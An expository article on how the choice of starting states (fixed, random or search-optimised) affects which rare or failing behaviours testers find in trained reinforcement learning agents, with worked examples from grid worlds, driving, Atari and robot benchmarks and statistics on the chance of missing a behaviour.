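# Starting states for exposing rare behaviour in trained reinforcement learning agents

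## Starting states, episodes and rare behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a robot simulation or a driving simulator, and receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. After training, people still need to find out how the agent behaves, usually by running it and watching. What they see depends on the starting state they choose for each run, such as a robot's posture and the ground it stands on, or a car's position at a junction and the traffic around it.

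Testers can reuse the starting state from the agent's training, draw starting states at random, or use a search algorithm to look for states from which the agent behaves differently or fails. Such a search takes many runs, so it is worthwhile only if it finds behaviour that the other two methods miss.

### States, episodes and returns

A *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment. In each state the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. The agent's *policy*, written π, is the trained rule it uses to pick actions. For a state s, the policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a. In most current work the policy is a neural network. The policy changes during training and stays fixed during testing.

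An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It begins in a *starting state*, s₀, and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The *start distribution*, μ, is the probability distribution of the starting state, written s₀ ~ μ. Training and testing can use different start distributions. A start distribution can put all its probability on a single state, so that every episode begins in that state.

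The starting state includes everything the environment sets at the beginning, which is often far more than the agent's position. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot must cross rough ground. In that environment, 15 numbers describe the start, including the terrain. CARLA, a driving simulator, needed 66 numbers to fix the route, the weather, the car's own initial condition and the positions of the other vehicles.

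A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the episode. It produces a *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, …), the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where n is the *episode length*, the number of steps. Rollouts from the same starting state can differ, because the policy may choose actions at random and the environment may have random events. If both are deterministic, the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

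### A running example: FlatGrid11

FlatGrid11 is a very simple environment from *hyphi gym* (Altmann, 2024), a collection of test environments for studying how robust agents are. The grid measures 11 by 11 cells, and a wall around the edge leaves the agent 9 by 9, or 81, cells with no obstacles. The agent observes the whole grid and moves one cell up, right, down or left. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the target gives 50, and the episode ends at the target or after 100 steps.

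Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, trained an agent in this grid with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy. All training episodes began in the same cell. The researchers stopped after 35,000 steps, when the agent had only just become confident at reaching the target. They did so on purpose, since an agent at that stage has probably not explored the whole grid, and they wanted one that would sometimes fail. From its training cell the agent reaches the target in 16 steps and scores 50 − 16 = 34. (The score is a plain sum. Training algorithms usually discount rewards that come later.)

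Under the rules, an agent that took a shortest route from every cell would never score below 34, because no two of the 81 cells are more than 16 moves apart. From a cell next to the target, it would score 49. An agent that arrived on the last step would score −50, and one that never arrived would score −100.

The real agent reached the target from most random starting cells, but Altmann and colleagues' search also found cells from which it did not. In their appendix, they single out one behaviour, a standstill, as especially interesting and note that random draws did not always produce the starting states that lead to it.

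### Three meanings of "rare behaviour"

A tester who reports "rare" behaviour may mean that it is improbable, that it is a failure, or that it differs from what the agent usually does.

Behaviour is improbable only relative to a start distribution, so a claim that it is improbable needs to name the distribution. Suppose the FlatGrid11 agent stood still from exactly one cell, other than its training cell. The probability of starting there is zero under the training distribution and 1 in 81, about 1.2%, under a uniform draw over the 81 cells. Measured failure rates also depend on the distribution. Kang and colleagues drew 1,000 random starting configurations for each of their agents and found failure rates of 1.6% in BipedalWalker, 7.2% in CARLA and 1.1% in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. They had picked agents with low failure rates, and drawing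 the configurations differently could have given different figures.

The tester writes the rule that defines failure. Kang and colleagues call any failed episode a crash, even if nothing collides. The MountainCar agent crashes if it has not passed a set position within 200 steps, and the CARLA agent crashes if it hits something or has not reached its destination within 200 steps. The walking robot crashes if it falls within 300 steps. A robot that stood still for the whole test would therefore pass, whereas an agent in FlatGrid11 fails by standing still.

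A failure also counts against the agent only if the task was possible from that start. The task is always possible in FlatGrid11. In CARLA, nobody can check every combination of 66 numbers by hand, so Kang and colleagues count a failing start as valid only when a separately trained and very reliable agent completes the task from it. This check is conservative because it discards any solvable start from which both agents fail.

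Unusual behaviour differs from the agent's other behaviour. To call a trajectory unusual, a tester needs a set of trajectories to compare it with and a measure of how much it differs from them, but does not need a rule for what counts as success.

Some invented rollouts in FlatGrid11 show how the three meanings come apart. "Improbable" in the table refers to the training start distribution.

| Rollout | Return | Improbable? | Failure? | Unusual? |
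|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts one step along its usual path and follows the path to the target | 35 | yes | no | no |
| The agent starts elsewhere, wanders, and arrives after 40 steps | 10 | yes | no | yes |
| The agent starts elsewhere and stands still for 100 steps | −100 | yes | yes | yes |
| A barely trained agent stands still from its training cell, as it does from every other cell | −100 | no | yes | no |

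The word "rare" needs care for two reasons. Any start outside the training cell is improbable under the training distribution (first row), but many such starts lead to nothing new. Failure can also be common, since an agent can fail all the time (last row).

Real tests show the same separation. Kang and colleagues measured the number and variety of crashes separately, and the method that caused the most crashes produced rather similar ones. A tester therefore has to decide what to look for before choosing a search method. Strictly speaking, only improbable behaviour is rare, and "failure" and "unusual behaviour" are clearer names for the rest.

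### Why testers work through the starting state

A tester can also provoke an agent by distorting what it observes, using the gradients of the agent's neural network to help choose the distortion. Kang and colleagues note that such adversarial methods often need access to the network's internals and usually take a long time.

Changing the starting state does not change the policy, so the agent's behaviour still comes from its training. The agent also receives no false information. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish their tests from adversarial attacks on this basis in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the actual situation in a game, whereas many attacks change only the agent's perception of it.

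The tester can also treat the policy as a black box, supplying states and recording actions. Altmann and colleagues describe their search this way, but the tester also needs the probability that the policy gave to each action it took, because those probabilities are part of the score that guides the search. A tester who saw only the chosen actions could still start the agent anywhere, but could not compute that part of the score.

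The tester needs control of the environment. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game Amidar so that they could alter it in ways that ordinary play does not allow. Putting a simulated car into a chosen traffic situation is easier than arranging the same situation on a road.

Researchers can replay a rare behaviour after finding it. In Gymnasium, a programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, every episode begins with a reset function. Farama Foundation's *Create a Custom Environment* explains that this function accepts a seed, a number that makes the environment's random draws repeatable. Storing the starting state and seed therefore makes it possible to recreate the same situation, though a policy that chooses its actions at random needs a fixed seed too. In a robot-arm task where the target normally appears at a random position, Altmann and colleagues removed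 this source of chance from the rollouts by making the position part of the starting state.

### Reachable and unreachable starting states

Some starting states are ones the agent could have reached on its own, while others exist only because a tester created them. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) define a state as *reachable* if some sequence of actions from one of the training starts leads to it with a probability above zero. An agent that starts in a reachable state therefore cannot get to an unreachable one by acting.

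Their example is a grid of four rooms with doorways between them. If the tester only moves or turns the agent, the new start is reachable, because the agent could have walked there. Moving the goal or the doorways to an arrangement that training never included makes the start unreachable, because no action moves either. Similarly, in a driving test, a dry start is reachable only if some training episodes were dry, because a driver cannot stop the rain.

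Witty and colleagues divide the reachable states further. *On-policy* states are those that the agent meets, with more than negligible probability, when it follows its own policy from its usual start. *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would reach but this one does not. In FlatGrid11, nothing blocks the agent, so it can reach all 81 cells from the training cell. The trained agent's usual route takes 16 steps and so touches at most 17 cells, leaving at least 64 off its path. The agent may have visited many of these while exploring during training, but Witty and colleagues point out that an outside tester generally cannot know, because the training record is often unavailable.

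Moving only the agent can create a starting state that is unreachable in normal play. In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player walks along the lines of a board and scores the first time it visits each segment, while enemies move along the same lines. Witty and colleagues placed the player at a random point, not one chosen to be difficult, on an otherwise fresh board. No sequence of moves produces that state, since the player would have filled in segments on the way and the enemies would have moved meanwhile. The trained agent mostly stayed where it was and often completed no segments before the episode ended.

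If an agent fails from a reachable start, more exploration in training could have prevented the failure, and it may recur in use if a push or an unlucky action takes the agent off its normal path. Failure from an unreachable start shows that the agent did not generalise to conditions that its training could never have produced. How much this matters depends on whether the agent will meet such conditions.

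Training scores are a poor guide to how agents perform from new starting states. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 40 starting states and varied how long each agent kept exploring. They then tested them from 40 new reachable starts and from 40 more in which the room layout was also new. The agents that had explored longer did better on both sets, although all the agents scored nearly the same on the training starts.

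### The question

In FlatGrid11, a tester could run the agent from all 81 cells. A CARLA start consists of 66 numbers, which have too many combinations to try them all, so testers have to choose. Do fixed or random starting states show as much of an agent's behaviour as optimised ones, which are found by a search that follows a score? The answer may depend on the aim, because REACT, the search that Altmann and colleagues built, looks for starts that lead to different behaviour, while the methods that Kang and colleagues compared look mainly for crashes.

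The answer also depends on how one measures variety in behaviour. Altmann and colleagues compared the spread of returns and of trajectory lengths. These measures are easy to compute and apply to almost any task, but they do not distinguish between two rollouts that cross the grid by opposite edges, since both have the same return and length.

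## What a fixed starting state shows

The simplest test runs the agent many times from one starting state, usually the one from training. How much new behaviour each further run shows depends on how random the policy and the environment are.

If neither the policy nor the environment is random, the agent can take only one action from s₀, a₀ = π(s₀), and the environment's rule f gives only one next state, s₁ = f(s₀, a₀). The same holds at every later step, so a thousand rollouts all repeat one trajectory. The tester has made only one observation, so the lack of spread in the returns is not evidence of precision. If the FlatGrid11 agent always took its most probable action, the tester would see only its usual walk to the target and learn nothing about the cells off that path.

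### The same score every time

Liu (2021), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations*, encountered this effect in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The starting state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The environment normally draws each of these at random between −0.05 and 0.05.

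Liu's agents learned from a human trainer's corrections rather than by reinforcement learning, but the argument still applies because it requires only a deterministic policy that has stopped changing. Liu trained six agents with one algorithm and tested each for 3,000 episodes. Five scored 200 in every episode. The sixth mostly scored between 60 and 140, so Liu narrowed the range of its random starting states in stages. Its scores moved closer together as the range shrank. When all four numbers in the starting state were set to zero, every episode scored 163.

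A tester who used only the zero state would have reported a score of 163 every time, which is better than most of the agent's ordinary results. Other fixed starts also gave constant scores, but these did not fall steadily as the starting numbers moved away from zero, so they could not have been predicted from the score at zero. Liu attributes the problem to too little training from particular starting states, and ten more training episodes were enough to fix it. The size of the gap is specific to this agent, the worst of six, but any deterministic policy would likewise repeat its score from a fixed start.

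### How game benchmarks varied the start

Atari games raised the same problem on a larger scale. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a platform for testing learning programs on dozens of Atari 2600 games. In its early versions, each game always began in the same state and almost none contained randomness, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses.

A high score from a fixed start in a deterministic game doesn't show whether an agent responds to what is on the screen or just repeats actions that worked before. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It records the sequences of play it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. The Brute beat DQN (deep Q-network), a well-known learning method, in two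 of five games. In Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points against DQN's 3,501. When they added some randomness throughout each game, the Brute averaged 308 points in Asterix and DQN averaged 3,123.

Researchers had already tried several remedies by then, and Machado and colleagues listed the objections to each. One remedy was to start each episode with a random number of *no-ops* (actions that do nothing), from 0 to 30, so that enemies and other moving objects are in different positions when the agent starts to play. The agent keeps full control of its actions. But the effect varies between games (there is none in Freeway), the game is still deterministic after the wait, and methods like the Brute still do well. There are also at most 31 starting states, so a deterministic policy can produce at most 31 trajectories per game, however many episodes the tester runs.

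Another remedy was to start each episode at a random moment from a recording of human play. These *human starts* put the agent into much more varied situations. The game is still deterministic from there, though, and whoever selects the moments may bias the result. Scores from different starts are also hard to compare, since a late start leaves fewer points to win.

The alternative is to keep the start fixed and add randomness during the episode. Replacing an occasional action with a random one can kill the player in a game such as Q\*bert, where one wrong hop takes the player off the edge of a pyramid. Making each action last for a random number of frames prevents the agent from reacting until the action ends. Machado and colleagues preferred *sticky actions*, where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent can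 still choose a different action at the next step. They acknowledged that any such method takes away some control throughout the episode, but DQN's scores in the five games changed little.

Sticky actions make rollouts from one starting state differ, so they test whether an agent copes with small disturbances. But every rollout still begins in the same state, so if an agent misbehaves only in some distant state, a tester will see it only when the randomly repeated actions happen to lead there.

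### What evaluation suites do now

Most Atari implementations still default to a maximum of 30 no-ops, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the same maximum in a protocol limited to 100,000 training steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combine up to 30 no-ops with 25% sticky actions.

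Practice varies, however. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for the ALE, the v5 versions of the games have 25% sticky actions, while the "most popular" versions, NoFrameskip-v4, have none. The setting can lower an agent's score, so comparisons must account for it. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that 25% was chosen because it was the highest value at which human players noticed no lag. It also urges researchers to keep the default and report it.

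LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot manipulation tasks, comes with official starting states. *PAIR* (2026), for example, ran each task 50 times from these states. The models tested this way are mostly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Many learn mainly from demonstrations, so their results are better evidence about the test protocol than about reinforcement learning.

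Standard LIBERO scores are now very high, and researchers have begun to ask what explains them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with more than 90% success fell to 0% after changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. That result combines the effects of several changes. *RageVLA* (2026) separates them and reports that the model OpenVLA solved none of the tests with moved objects, although its overall score was 0.52. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a smaller drop for one model, from 96.75% success on standard LIBERO to 60.77% on the episodes of LIBERO-Plus, an extended version, that changed the robot's own starting state. The same model succeeded in 94.92% of episodes when only the lighting changed, though the changes were not equally difficult. Both *RoboSeed* and *PAIR* report results on the fixed starts and on LIBERO-Plus, so readers can compare them with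 earlier results and also assess robustness.

### From a narrow start to a wider one

Some studies of reinforcement learning agents allow a cleaner comparison because they change only the starting state. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, did this with four simulated bodies that learn to move: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged Walker2D, the one-legged Hopper, and HalfCheetah, a running animal seen from the side. These environments normally begin in almost the same pose every time, with each joint angle between −0.1 and 0.1. Reda and colleagues instead drew each angle from [κθ_min, κθ_max], where θ_min and θ_max are the joint's limits, so at κ = 1 a joint can start anywhere in its range. They label the normal, narrow start κ = 0.

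A policy trained on narrow starts may get a lower return from wider starts even if narrow training did no harm, because some poses are bad for any policy. Reda and colleagues therefore also trained policies on the wide starts used in the test. The difference between the two groups' average returns, each over ten training runs, estimates how much return is lost by training on narrow starts.

| Body | κ in the test | Return after training on the same wide starts | Return after training on the narrow start |
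|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

Walker2D policies trained on narrow starts averaged a return of 2,459 from those starts. From starts at κ = 0.5, their return was only a ninth of that of policies trained at κ = 0.5. HalfCheetah lost no return from narrow training. Reda and colleagues suggest that Ant and HalfCheetah are so stable on the ground that they soon settle into similar positions, whatever pose they start in. This explanation fits HalfCheetah better than Ant, whose return after narrow training was about half that of the matching group. The paper's figures for Hopper are identical at κ = 0.5 and κ = 1, probably by mistake. In most of the environments, agents trained on wide starts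 learned more slowly and ended with a lower return.

Agents that seem similar when started from their training states can also behave differently when started elsewhere. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, used BabyAI and MiniGrid, two collections of grid worlds where an agent moves between rooms and does tasks such as fetching a ball. They trained a policy on expert demonstrations, then improved it with different reinforcement learning algorithms on 50 fixed combinations of layout and task. To choose new starting states for the test, they ran the original policy 100 times in each combination with extra randomness in its actions, then picked 10 random positions in each room it had entered. The tasks were still solvable from these positions, but a successful route could be very different from the one the agent had practised.

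In the Four Rooms task, agents trained with PPO succeeded in 89.2% of episodes from the training starts, and agents trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, succeeded in 89.6%. From the new positions, the PPO agents succeeded in 15.3% of episodes and the REINFORCE agents in 82.7%. The new positions were probably not much harder in themselves, because the original policy's success rate fell only from 70.4% to 65.0%. Across all five tasks, PPO improved on the original policy from the training starts, but from the new positions it did worse than the original in four of them, so testing only from the training starts would have shown only the improvement.

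The researchers' own algorithm held up best in Four Rooms, at 88.7%. It rewards groups of trajectories that are both successful and varied, and it restarts many training rollouts from states partway through earlier ones. Either feature could explain the result.

Witty and colleagues had found that a small change could expose a similar weakness in Amidar. They marked one of the board's 88 line segments as already filled and left everything else as it was in training. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level as before, but it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. The altered boards were still playable, since an agent trained on boards with a few filled segments earned 77% of the standard agent's reward, and one trained from random player positions earned 90%.

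They also tested states that the agent could have reached but normally did not. They created these states by letting a person or a differently trained agent play for 100 to 900 steps before the tested agent took over, or by forcing the tested agent to take 10 or 20 random actions partway through its own play. The agent's network estimates how much reward is still to come, and the researchers compared this estimate with what the agent then earned. In ordinary play, the errors were small and went in both directions. In the unusual states and on the altered boards, the estimate was always too high. A tester who used only the normal start would have trusted both the agent and its estimate, and the estimate would not have shown where the agent did badly.

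More varied training helped here too. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the standard agent from human starts and on the altered boards. All these results come from one game and one family of networks, but they agree with the locomotion and grid-world results.

### A coin that never moved

A tester can vary nearly every part of a starting state and still miss a problem in the part that stays fixed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 points, for reaching the coin. A program generated a wide variety of training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

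An agent that has learned to get the coin and an agent that has learned to run to the right behave identically in such levels and earn the same return, so more levels of this kind could not have distinguished them. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could get to. The agent still avoided the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. A level with a moved coin is an unreachable starting state, like the four-room grid with a moved goal.

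Even after the coin has moved, a success rate can make an agent's failure to seek it look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent collected the coin somewhat more often than that, so it may not have been completely indifferent to it.

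A little variation in training had a large effect in this game. Langosco and colleagues got much better results after placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area in training. Testers therefore cannot assume that slight variation in training has removed such a problem, and to find it they need to know which parts of the starting state never changed.

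### Where fixed starts are useful

Fixed starts are still the better choice for some jobs, above all for comparing two policies. Suppose policies A and B each get n rollouts, and their returns have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B over the start distribution. If each policy gets its own random starts, the difference between their average returns has a variance of

(σ_A² + σ_B²) / n.

If both run from the same n starts, the variance is

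(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between their returns across the starts. Starts that are hard for one policy are often hard for the other, which makes ρ positive and the comparison more precise at no extra cost. The official LIBERO states provide such a shared set. So does a single training start, which Altmann and colleagues use as a baseline for their search, but a comparison from one start holds only for that start. PPO and REINFORCE looked equal in Four Rooms until the starting positions changed.

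Fixed starts also suit regression tests, which developers rerun after a change to check that nothing has broken. If a deterministic policy scored 163 from the zero state yesterday and scores 150 today, either the policy or the simulator has changed, and developers can tell without a statistical test. With random starts, the ordinary spread in the scores of Liu's weakest agent would have hidden a 13-point difference.

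Once any method has found a failure, the tester can go back to the stored start and change one part at a time to find out which part matters, as Witty and colleagues did with the line segment. After retraining, the tester can use the same start to check whether the repair worked there.

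## Random starting states and the chance of missing a behaviour

A test from a chosen starting state shows what the policy does from that state. Testers who draw starting states at random can calculate their chance of missing a behaviour, but only for a specified distribution of starting states. A report that an agent passed a test "from random starts" therefore means little unless it gives the distribution.

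Suppose a tester draws the starting state s from a distribution μ, and a rollout from s shows some behaviour with probability q(s). The probability that one random rollout shows the behaviour is

p = Σ μ(s) q(s),

summed over all starting states. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, q(s) is always 0 or 1, and p is the total probability that μ gives to the starts that trigger the behaviour.

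### Choosing a distribution

The easiest method is to draw each number in the starting state uniformly from its range. This requires no knowledge of the agent, and gives states the agent has never visited the same chance as familiar ones. But the distribution of starting states depends on which numbers describe them. For example, if the start includes a target somewhere in a disc and the tester draws its direction and distance from the centre uniformly, half of the targets land within half the radius of the centre, which is only a quarter of the disc's area. Drawing horizontal and vertical coordinates uniformly instead, and redrawing any point outside the disc, spreads the targets evenly. Both methods can accurately be described as uniform. Discarding impossible starts also changes the distribution. Altmann and colleagues discard any starting state that cannot produce a rollout, so their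 draws cover only the valid ones.

A tester can also record the states that the agent visits in ordinary episodes and restart it from some of them. These states occur in practice, but restarting from them may reveal nothing new. If the FlatGrid11 agent always takes its most probable action, a restart from any cell on its usual path repeats the rest of that path. The method is more useful when the policy or the environment is random enough that the agent sometimes leaves its usual path. States from the same episode also resemble each other, so a tester who wants independent draws should take only one from each episode.

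Other policies visit states that are further from those the agent usually visits. Witty and colleagues used states from human play and from differently trained agents, and Hamid and colleagues used a noisier version of their original policy. All such states are reachable, but which ones are sampled depends on the policy chosen. A policy that moves at random stays close to where it began, typically about four cells away after 16 moves on an open grid. A skilled policy travels further but seldom gets into awkward positions.

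The last option is to draw starts as often as they will occur in use. Software engineers call this the operational distribution. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a statistical account of software testing, notes that testers who sample this way are more likely to find the bugs that a customer would also find. Here p is the share of real episodes that will show the behaviour. However, the tester needs good data on use, and unusual conditions get very few draws. If one drive in 10,000 starts in fog, a sample of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no fog at all.

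A hypothetical fault in FlatGrid11 shows how much these choices can change p. Suppose a deterministic agent stands still whenever it starts in one of five of the 81 cells, none of them on its usual path. If the tester draws starting cells uniformly, p is 5/81, or 6.2%. If the tester draws them from the agent's usual path, p is zero. If they are drawn as they occur in use, and each of the five cells starts one episode in a thousand, p is 0.5%.

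### A uniform draw that is not quite uniform

A program can also skew the draw without anyone intending it. Altmann and colleagues' search represents a starting cell as a string of bits, because strings are easy to alter and recombine. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the longer sequel to the first REACT study, explain how a string becomes a cell. Each coordinate has m bits, which give a whole number k between 0 and 2^m − 1. In a grid with nine rows, the program picks row

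⌊9k / 2^m⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and it finds the column in the same way.

Four bits give 16 strings for nine rows. Seven rows get two strings each and the other two get one, so a random string is twice as likely to give some rows as others. Six bits give 64 strings, so one row gets eight and the rest get seven, a ratio of 1.14. These ratios apply to a single coordinate, although Altmann and colleagues give them as ratios between starting states. A cell needs both a row and a column, so the largest ratio between two cells is the square of the ratio for one coordinate.

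| Bits per coordinate | Strings per row | Most likely row against least likely | Most likely cell against least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3 or 4 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 7 or 8 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 14 or 15 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

The researchers also generated 81,000 random strings for each length from four to eight bits per coordinate and plotted the resulting states. The distribution was visibly uneven at four and five bits. They recommend a length at which no state is more than 1.25 times as likely as any other, and they chose six bits. Counted by whole cells, six bits slightly exceeds that limit, but this hardly matters because only one of the 81 cells is over it.

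The bias would be larger with four bits. Four of the cells would each have a probability of 1 in 256 instead of 1 in 81, so a behaviour that occurs only from one of them would take about three times as many draws to find. The bias can also affect comparisons, because the random baseline in both REACT studies is the search's first population, before any optimisation.

For continuous states, the formula gives every string its own value, so all values are equally likely. But there are gaps between the values, and random draws will never find a behaviour that occurs only inside a gap. In the robot-arm task, Altmann and colleagues used nine bits per coordinate, which puts neighbouring values less than 0.001 apart.

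### The chance of a miss

One random rollout fails to show a behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probability that n rollouts all fail to show it is

(1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester needs (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

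The invented agent stands still from five of the 81 possible starting cells in FlatGrid11. Ten uniform draws, the number used in the random baseline of the first REACT study, miss all five with probability (76/81)¹⁰, or about 53%. Drawing without repeats lowers this only to 51%. A tester who uses ten random starts is therefore slightly more likely than not to report that the agent never stands still.

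The same calculation applies to the failure rates that Kang and colleagues measured from random starts. The walking robot's rate was 1.6%, so a tester needs 186 random starts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Behaviour | p | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA failure | 7.2% | 47% | 0.1% | 41 |
| Triggered by 5 of 81 cells | 6.2% | 53% | 0.2% | 48 |
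| BipedalWalker failure | 1.6% | 85% | 20% | 186 |
| Triggered by 1 of 81 cells | 1.2% | 88% | 29% | 242 |
| MountainCar failure | 1.1% | 90% | 33% | 271 |
| One start in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 29,956 |

In FlatGrid11, testing each of the 81 cells once is a better way to find a behaviour that a single cell triggers than random sampling. It is certain to find the behaviour if the agent is deterministic, and it takes a third as many rollouts as random sampling.

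Testers usually do not know the failure rate p and have to infer an upper limit on it from their rollouts. If n independent rollouts show no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For small n, the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. The limit is 26% after ten rollouts without a failure and 0.3% after a thousand.

These figures are for a single behaviour. A tester who wants to see everything an agent does needs more draws. If there are ten separate behaviours, each with p = 1.6%, a tester who makes 186 draws has about a 5% chance of missing any given one, but about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten.

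With a fixed search budget, using a new starting state for every rollout is also better than repeating some of them. If the agent is deterministic, ten rollouts from one random cell miss the five-cell behaviour 94% of the time, compared with 53% for ten separate draws. Randomness in the policy narrows the difference but never makes repetition the better choice for finding a behaviour. Repeating a start is useful for measuring how reliably that start triggers the behaviour.

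### Estimating the share of unseen behaviour

The miss formula requires the tester to have a particular behaviour in mind. There is also a way to estimate how much behaviour remains unseen without knowing what it is. The tester sorts the n rollouts into kinds and counts f₁, the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next rollout will show a new kind is

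f₁ / n.

The estimate works because a rollout differs in kind from the other n − 1 in the sample only if its kind occurred once. So f₁/n is how often a rollout in the sample would have shown a new kind if it had come last. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

Suppose 40 random rollouts in FlatGrid11 all reach the target, and the tester sorts them by the route:

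| Kind of route | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Joins the usual path | 30 |
| Follows the opposite edge | 6 |
| Makes one short detour | 2 |
| Walks a long loop first | 1 |
| Passes the target and comes back | 1 |

Two kinds of behaviour occurred only once in the 40 rollouts, so the estimated chance that the next rollout shows something new is 2/40, or 5%. This estimate doesn't distinguish between one unseen kind with a probability of 5% and fifty with a probability of 0.1% each. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that earlier research on such estimates covers only the total probability of everything unseen.

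Böhme brought this method to fuzzing by treating a test campaign as a survey of species. An ecologist who catches many species only once each has probably missed others. In software, each test input is a caught insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found about 4,900 paths and no crash. It had reached 447 of those paths with only one input each, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. AFL already displayed the time since the last new path, but this was a much worse guide, because an estimate based on it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

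The estimate also limits the chance of a crash. If no input has crashed the program so far, every crashing path is still unseen, so the next input cannot be more likely to cause a crash than to take a new path. Similarly, no rollout in the FlatGrid11 example failed, so the estimated chance that the next one fails is at most 5%. This is only an estimate, whereas the calculation for clean results gives an upper limit of 7.2% from the same 40 rollouts, with a stated confidence of 95% and without sorting the routes. That limit is better for a tester who cares only about failure, but Good-Turing is more useful for judging how varied the agent's behaviour is.

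### When the estimate goes wrong

The number of rollouts limits the estimate's accuracy. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the average squared error, for the least favourable distribution, between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 40 rollouts, that is a typical error of 12 percentage points, more than twice the 5% estimate. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used an algorithm to search for better estimators for each sample. This cut the squared error to roughly 80% of Good-Turing's, which is not enough to make an estimate from 40 rollouts reliable.

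Very small probabilities cause a different problem. If the true value is one in a million, an error of one in a million is as large as the value itself. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the true value without some assumption about the distribution. Böhme's estimates performed well in experiments on six programs, which is encouraging but not a guarantee.

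The tester also has to decide what counts as a kind. Two robot trajectories are almost never identical, so if every small difference makes a new kind, all n rollouts are unique and the estimate stays at 100% however large n is. If the kinds are very broad, such as "arrives" and "does not arrive", the estimate soon drops to zero, though much variety may remain unseen within each kind.

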